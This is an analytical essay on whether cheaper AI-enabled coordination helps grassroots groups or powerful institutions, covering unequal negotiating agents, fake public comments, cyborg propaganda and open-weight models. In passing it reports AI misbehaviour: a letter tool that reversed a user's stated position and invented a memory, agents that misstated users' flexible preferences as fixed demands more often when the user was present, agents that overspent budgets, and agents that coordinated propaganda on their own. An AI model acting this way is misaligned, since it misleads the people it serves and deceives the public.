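Easier communication is not enough to produce larger or more successful campaigns. Social media made it much easier to gather a crowd, but Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and that their average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. This does not prove that online organising weakened the movements, because governments also became better at suppressing protest over the same period.

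*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarises a workshop of activists, researchers and technologists on what AI might add to such movements. Some organisers have used chatbots that talk with supporters and follow up to see whether they did what they had planned. These organisers were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine. Organisers could also use AI to analyse what people tell canvassers. In Belarus, activists promoted a chatbot as an election candidate to protest against limits on the opposition. In Venezuela, AI newsreaders reported on repression during the government's 2024 crackdown.

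These uses make it easier to contact people, listen to them and spread news, but they don't give people a reason to take part if they would rather leave the risk to others. One possible drawback discussed at the workshop is that AI would take over the routine work through which volunteers often learn to organise. Nobody yet knows whether the tools help movements win, and Chenoweth and colleagues planned the first rigorous evaluation for late 2026.

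In 2016 OUR Walmart, a group that campaigns for Walmart's workers, released WorkIt, an app that used IBM's Watson system to answer workers' questions about company policy and their rights. Walmart warned employees that the app was a scheme to collect their personal information. Even if such software costs little to run, an opponent can make recruitment harder by attacking people's trust in it.

Some effort is useful because it shows that people care. A reader made this point in reply to Krier on the Cosmos Institute's website, using the example of job applications. AI has made it easy to send a tailored CV to every employer, so employers now learn less about an applicant from receiving one. In the same way, 10,000 signatures that AI agents collected overnight may impress a company less than 500 people who came to a meeting.

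### Promises that no court can enforce

Even a large coalition that can bargain without transaction costs may be unable to make a deal with a powerful government. The political Coase theorem holds that without such costs, people would agree on efficient policies no matter who held power. The economist Daron Acemoglu objects that those in power cannot credibly promise not to use their power later, because no outside authority can enforce a contract against them.

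Suppose a ruler earns 10 a year from a monopoly that costs everyone else 30. If the citizens paid the ruler 20 a year to abolish it, both sides would be 10 a year better off. But a ruler who stays in power can take the 20 and restore the monopoly. If the ruler gives up power first, the citizens can stop paying. Both sides can foresee this, so they may never make the deal.

An ordinary company is easier to bargain with because a court can make it keep its promises. This enforcement can fail if a company becomes too important for a government to discipline, or if the other party is the government itself, as it was for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

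Krier replies that agents would record prices and deals publicly, so officials would face more political risk if they took bribes or seized property. He also argues that governments should use AI to check themselves, for example by auditing spending automatically and watching for regulators who serve the industries they regulate. Both would help where voters, courts or a rival party can act on what they learn. But a government that controls the auditing system can also change it or switch it off. Krier also relies on the state to enforce contracts, so his coalitions would depend on the institution they might most need to restrain.

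*The Political Coase Theorem* tested the commitment problem in a laboratory. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to bind themselves, even when some players had more ways than others or when using them meant giving up political power. The experiment supports Acemoglu's view that commitment matters. However, the researchers could enforce the rules of their game, whereas nobody can enforce rules on a sovereign government.

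Repeated payments could partly replace an enforcer. In the example, the citizens could pay the 20 at the end of each year in which the ruler has kept the monopoly closed. The ruler then gains 10 a year by keeping the promise, and the citizens gain 10 a year by continuing to pay. The citizens would have to collect the money every year and all stop paying at once if the ruler cheated, and AI could make both easier. But the arrangement works only while the ruler needs the citizens to pay willingly. A ruler who can take the 20 by force has no reason to give up the monopoly.

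## Do the many or the few gain more from cheaper coordination?

Companies and governments can use the same AI tools as the groups that oppose them. Easier organising therefore helps a weak group only if the group gains more from it than its opponent does.

Suppose a residents' association has 10 units of resources and uses 8 of them to find members, hold meetings and chase payments, leaving 2 for its campaign. The company it opposes has 100 units and uses 10 for management, leaving 90. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the remaining resources (m = 1), the residents have a 2 per cent chance. AI then halves the resources each side needs for these tasks. The residents now have 6 units for the campaign and the company has 95, so the residents' chance rises to 6 per cent. They gain more because organising had taken 80 per cent of their resources, while management had taken only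 10 per cent of the company's.

But the company can also afford more and better AI. If this triples what it gets out of its 95 units, while the residents use a basic product, their chance falls back to 2 per cent. Which effect is larger depends on the task:

| Task | How a strong side could gain | How a weak side could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | More agents and better ones | An agent where it had no negotiator |
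| Showing public support | Faked letters and posts | Letters from people who never had time to write |
| Carrying out decisions | Fewer officers and managers who might refuse | A small staff that can do the work of a large one |
| Obtaining AI | Control over models that others rent | Open-weight models that it can run itself |

### More agents and better ones

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, use that term for the differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to AI agents. They describe three dimensions:

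- Availability is whether someone can get an agent and use it, given its price, the law, their language and their skill with computers.
- Quality covers how intelligent, fast and reliable an agent is, which other software and data it can reach, and how it tends to behave.
- Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

Several mediocre agents can sometimes outperform one excellent agent, especially if they differ from one another. Additional copies of the same agent soon add little, so a company that runs 10,000 of them does not get 10,000 times the benefit of one.

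Agents also compete directly. One side's better negotiating agent can cost the other side money, whereas a better word processor does not make anyone else's letters worse.

Large companies can also use agents to negotiate contracts that were previously too small to be worth a buyer's time. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart now uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Some of those suppliers may have got good terms only because nobody at Walmart had time to haggle.

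### What a weaker negotiator costs

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings, such as a snowboard, for them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the deals from one. Two of the others tested unequal agents by giving each person an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

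For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These gaps were 12 to 13 per cent of the average price of about $20. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. People might look more closely at a house sale than at a $20 trade. But these participants could compare four sets of results, while a real customer would see only one.

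In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, cars and homes, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount off the list price | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6% | Same |
| Weak | Strong | 3–5% | 1–2% higher |
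| Strong | Weak | 11–17% | 7–14% lower |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. The last column also understates the harm to sellers, because it measures price rather than profit. If a shop pays 80 for something it normally sells for 100, a 10 per cent price cut halves its profit.

The smallest Qwen model also went over its user's budget about 12 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Agents overspent mostly when the budget was low, so the users who could least afford it were most at risk. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget, and the seller's agent then asked for that amount even when it was above the list price.

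Cheap models have improved since then. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest group in none. If models as capable as the middle group become cheap, people with basic agents will probably agree to few such contracts.

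People with weaker models may still get a smaller share of the gains. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. But a model's strength was a poor guide to its share when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent as a seller against other companies' best models. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that Doubao 2.0 Pro settled after about two rounds with 55 per cent of the gains, while GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 held out for four or five rounds and got at least 75 per cent.

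In Liang and Xu's experiments, the level of patience that users set for their agents explained 90 per cent of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. Changing this setting costs nothing, which should help people who can't afford the best model. But the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling, so choosing it takes some knowledge. According to *Agentic Interactions*, people differ a lot in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it does what they want. In Anthropic's market, telling agents to be aggressive had no significant effect, so a precise instruction about patience may matter more than a tough tone.

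### Agents for people who had no negotiator

Many people now have nobody to bargain for them. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, even a weak agent got its user 3 to 5 per cent off the list price, so these people could gain from having one. The discount may overstate the benefit, because sellers who expect everyone to haggle may raise their list prices.

Agents could also compare shops, flag misleading prices and claim benefits that people miss because the forms are too long. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents could reduce that power even if they create new inequalities. It mentions two remedies for unequal agents. Everyone could have a basic agent, as Krier proposes, or agents could deal only with others of similar ability. The second remedy would work in a market with many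 traders, but not for a tenant who has to deal with one landlord.

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", a right to an AI agent good enough to be useful, even if other people can buy better ones. They warn that a government that guaranteed this right through a single provider could become locked in to that provider.

Weak parties can also share a strong agent. Suppose the best agent costs $1,000 per negotiation and would save a household $30 more on its energy bill than a basic agent would. No household would hire it alone, but 100 households with the same supplier could hire it together for $10 each, leaving each household $20 better off. The energy company can spread the cost of its own agent over all its customers without organising anyone. Even with equal access to models, the households would therefore have a coordination problem that the company does not have.

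### Letters that nobody wrote

Officials have traditionally treated letters as a sign of what the public cares about, because writing one takes effort. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell when nobody had made that effort. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that response rates to the two kinds differed by only about 2 percentage points. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but about 4 points lower for the AI's emails on policing, abortion and taxes.

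A reply does not show that the legislator was persuaded, or even read the email personally. But GPT-3 made mistakes that newer models rarely make, such as signing a letter "Rebecca Johnson" after describing the writer as a single father.

Suppose an official thinks that one proposal in five faces real public opposition. When opposition is real, a flood of letters arrives half the time. When it is not, someone fakes a flood only 2 per cent of the time, because faking is expensive. If a flood arrives, the chance that opposition is real is

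(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 86 per cent

If faking becomes so easy that floods of fake letters also arrive half the time, the same calculation gives 20 per cent, which is what the official believed before opening the mail, so the letters no longer provide any information. A company can still send lobbyists or pay for a study, but a group whose main resource is its number of supporters loses its best way of showing how many it has.

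Fake public comments were easier to catch before AI could write a different text for every name. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its rules for internet providers. Only 6 per cent were unique, and seven texts made up 38 per cent of the total.

A California case shows how hard such campaigns are to check, even if AI had no part in it. In June 2025 the air-pollution authority for the Los Angeles region considered fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the authority received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the fees by seven votes to five.

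Staff then wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two had sent an email and three knew nothing about it, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Five replies are far too few to estimate how many emails were fake. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign. The emails also may not have decided the vote. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes that almost 40 local governments opposed the fees and that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

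Large numbers of fake letters should matter less where officials do not count letters. US law requires federal agencies to consider the arguments in public comments, but not how many people made them (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). But a large group with one simple objection then gets no credit for its size.

### Who writes to officials now?

Letters to Congress have never represented everyone equally. Neblo (2025) told a congressional committee that probably only about one American adult in seven contacts their member of Congress in a year, and that education is one of the best predictors of political engagement. People who find writing difficult, or who work long hours, have the most to gain from a machine that writes for them.

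Some ordinary people seem to be using AI to complain to regulators. US consumers sent their financial regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, five times as many complaints by September 2026, and Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI. Other causes may have contributed, and the number of complaints does not show how many were justified.

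More complaints also mean less attention for each. McCabe, in *Arguing with the Machine*, argues that a conscientious legislator who answers every AI-written argument point by point becomes an unpaid debating partner for somebody's chatbot. Still, people who used to be silent can gain. Suppose an office can investigate 50 complaints a month and picks them at random. It used to receive 90 from graduates and 10 from non-graduates, so it investigated about five from non-graduates. If it now receives 250 from each group, it investigates about 25 from each. The chance that any one complaint is investigated falls from 50% to 10%, but non-graduates get five times as many investigations.

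This benefit disappears if one company can send 5,000 complaints under invented names. Officials therefore need to know that each message comes from a different real person, even if a machine helped write it. The California authority is considering a secure website for comments. Kreps and Kriner suggest relying more on opinion polls and public meetings. But identity checks exclude people without the right documents and expose dissidents to governments that punish them.

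A genuine group could also prove its support in advance, which a campaign with invented supporters could not do. It could ask its 10,000 supporters to agree to a possible phone call and let an independent body call 200 of them at random. If 190 confirmed that they had signed, the share of real signatures among all 10,000 would probably be between 91 and 98 per cent.

### Real people with machine-written posts

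Checking identities would not stop what Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call cyborg propaganda, in which real people post messages that a central organiser's AI has written for them. They classify online campaigns by who owns the accounts and who writes the words:

| | People write the words | Software writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| Real people's accounts | Grassroots action | Cyborg propaganda |
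| Fake accounts | Troll farms | Bot networks |

An organiser chooses a message, such as opposition to a tax bill. Software rewrites it for each participant, imitating the style of their past posts, and sends it to their phone, where they tap to post it. Their friends see an opinion in the voice of someone they know, while the platform receives thousands of different texts from real accounts. The organiser can then track reactions and adjust the next message. One product of this kind, LogiVote, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

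Kunst and colleagues also consider a more favourable view, in which such tools "unionize" influence. Wealthy people and politicians already have press officers and large audiences. Five thousand nurses who agree about staffing but dislike writing could use the same software to be heard. The nurses would be honest about what they believe, but on Kunst and colleagues' account readers would still be deceived, because they would think thousands of people had reached and expressed the same view independently.

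Telling readers that AI wrote a message may not help. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made political messages no less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels. This is reasonable if people are judging an argument on its merits. Readers would learn more about public opinion from a label showing how many posts came from the same organiser.

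Fully automated campaigns may also become harder to detect. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents can coordinate without human direction and create the illusion of public consensus. Identity checks do work against these campaigns, because no real people are behind the accounts.

### Fewer people who can refuse

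Leaders who replace officers and managers with loyal AI systems, which Stead and Hobbs call unitary leadership, have fewer people to organise.

Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each of whom is 95 per cent likely to obey. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. If AI systems replace 17 of them, the chance that the other three all obey is 86 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the leader still has fewer people to persuade. Fewer people can also demand a share of the state's income in return for their loyalty. Similarly, a chief executive with fewer managers has fewer people who might object, resign or tell a regulator.

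Large protests succeed partly by making soldiers and officials more likely to refuse orders. If AI systems that cannot refuse replaced these people, protest movements could lose much of what they gain from easier organising, because making a crowd larger would have little effect.

The many may instead gain more. A ministry with thousands of staff could already do most of what mattered to it, while a campaign with three employees might now do the work of thirty. A leader who replaces officers with AI also comes to depend on whoever builds, updates and runs it, and these suppliers may object, as Anthropic did.

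Officials could also use AI to organise. Suppose each of the 20 officers would refuse the order if at least nine others did, but none dares to ask. A confidential AI agent could collect their answers and reveal them only once ten had agreed. The officers would need to communicate privately, because if the leader's security service could read their messages, it would have a list of disloyal officers. Laws that require several named people to approve the use of force would also preserve the chance of a refusal, if enforced.

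### Renting AI from an opponent

Residents who oppose a data centre may be organising with a model hosted by the data centre's owner. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories*, explains that companies hosting models can detect covert influence campaigns, limit how much they generate or shut them down, which he mentions as an obstacle to propagandists. The same controls would let a company interrupt a legitimate campaign against itself, and its software might mistake thousands of similar letters from real residents for a fake campaign.

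A host has commercial reasons not to do this, since other customers would hear about it and could move to a competitor. Large organisations also depend on AI suppliers but usually have more alternatives. Sharp and colleagues expect people with the fewest other resources to rely most on their agents, and so to suffer most when a service changes or fails. Hosted services also give users little control over updates, so a group's agent could start behaving differently in the middle of a negotiation.

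Open-weight models solve part of this problem. At an assumed $2.50 an hour each, renting sixteen H100 chips to run a large model such as Kimi K2 would cost $40 an hour, or $28,800 for a 30-day campaign. That is about $3 each for 10,000 members, but $288 each for 100. A small group could use a hosted model for everyday work and keep a smaller open model on a laptop as a backup, which would cost almost nothing until it was needed. The group would still need someone who knows how to set up the model, and Sharp and colleagues expect the need for this expertise to favour organisations with more money.

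Open models also help people who fake support. Olejnik considers models that run on a propagandist's own computer more dangerous than hosted ones, because no security team can watch them. Open models therefore make coalitions less dependent on AI companies, but also make it more important for officials and platforms to check which supporters are real.

### Who writes the agents' instructions?

Even a real person with a good model can end up supporting the wrong side if somebody else has written its instructions. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, asking them to help end a lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. Its website offered to write a personal letter to the state's attorney general, who had brought the lawsuit with 11 others. A film researcher typed a message thanking him for working to "BLOCK THE MERGER". The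 site produced a letter in the researcher's name that urged him to drop his opposition and included an invented memory of unemployment, according to The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*

The researcher saw the draft and did not have to send it. But someone in a hurry might have sent it, and officials would have counted a supporter of the lawsuit as an opponent.

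Agents can also misstate their users' wishes without anyone intending it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared negotiations in which a user took part with ones in which the agents worked alone. Agents presented flexible preferences as fixed demands in 17 per cent of runs with a user present and 3 per cent of runs without one. One user described a target as "not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

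Agents that invent fixed demands could cause trouble for a coalition in which everyone has to agree. If each of 20 members' agents had a 17 per cent chance of inventing one, at least one agent would do so 98 per cent of the time. Even at 3 per cent, it would happen almost half the time. The experiment did not involve coalitions, and agents' mistakes may not be independent, but the risk grows with the number of members. A group could reduce it by having each agent report its member's minimum as a number the member has confirmed.

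Members also need to know who controls and pays for a shared tool. The Neighbors group's co-founder, who also founded the company that supplied the letter-writing AI, would not say who funds the campaign. Kunst and colleagues propose treating organisers of such campaigns like political action committees, the US campaign groups that have to report their donors. Small volunteer groups would find the paperwork harder than companies would, so such a rule would need to exempt campaigns below a certain size.
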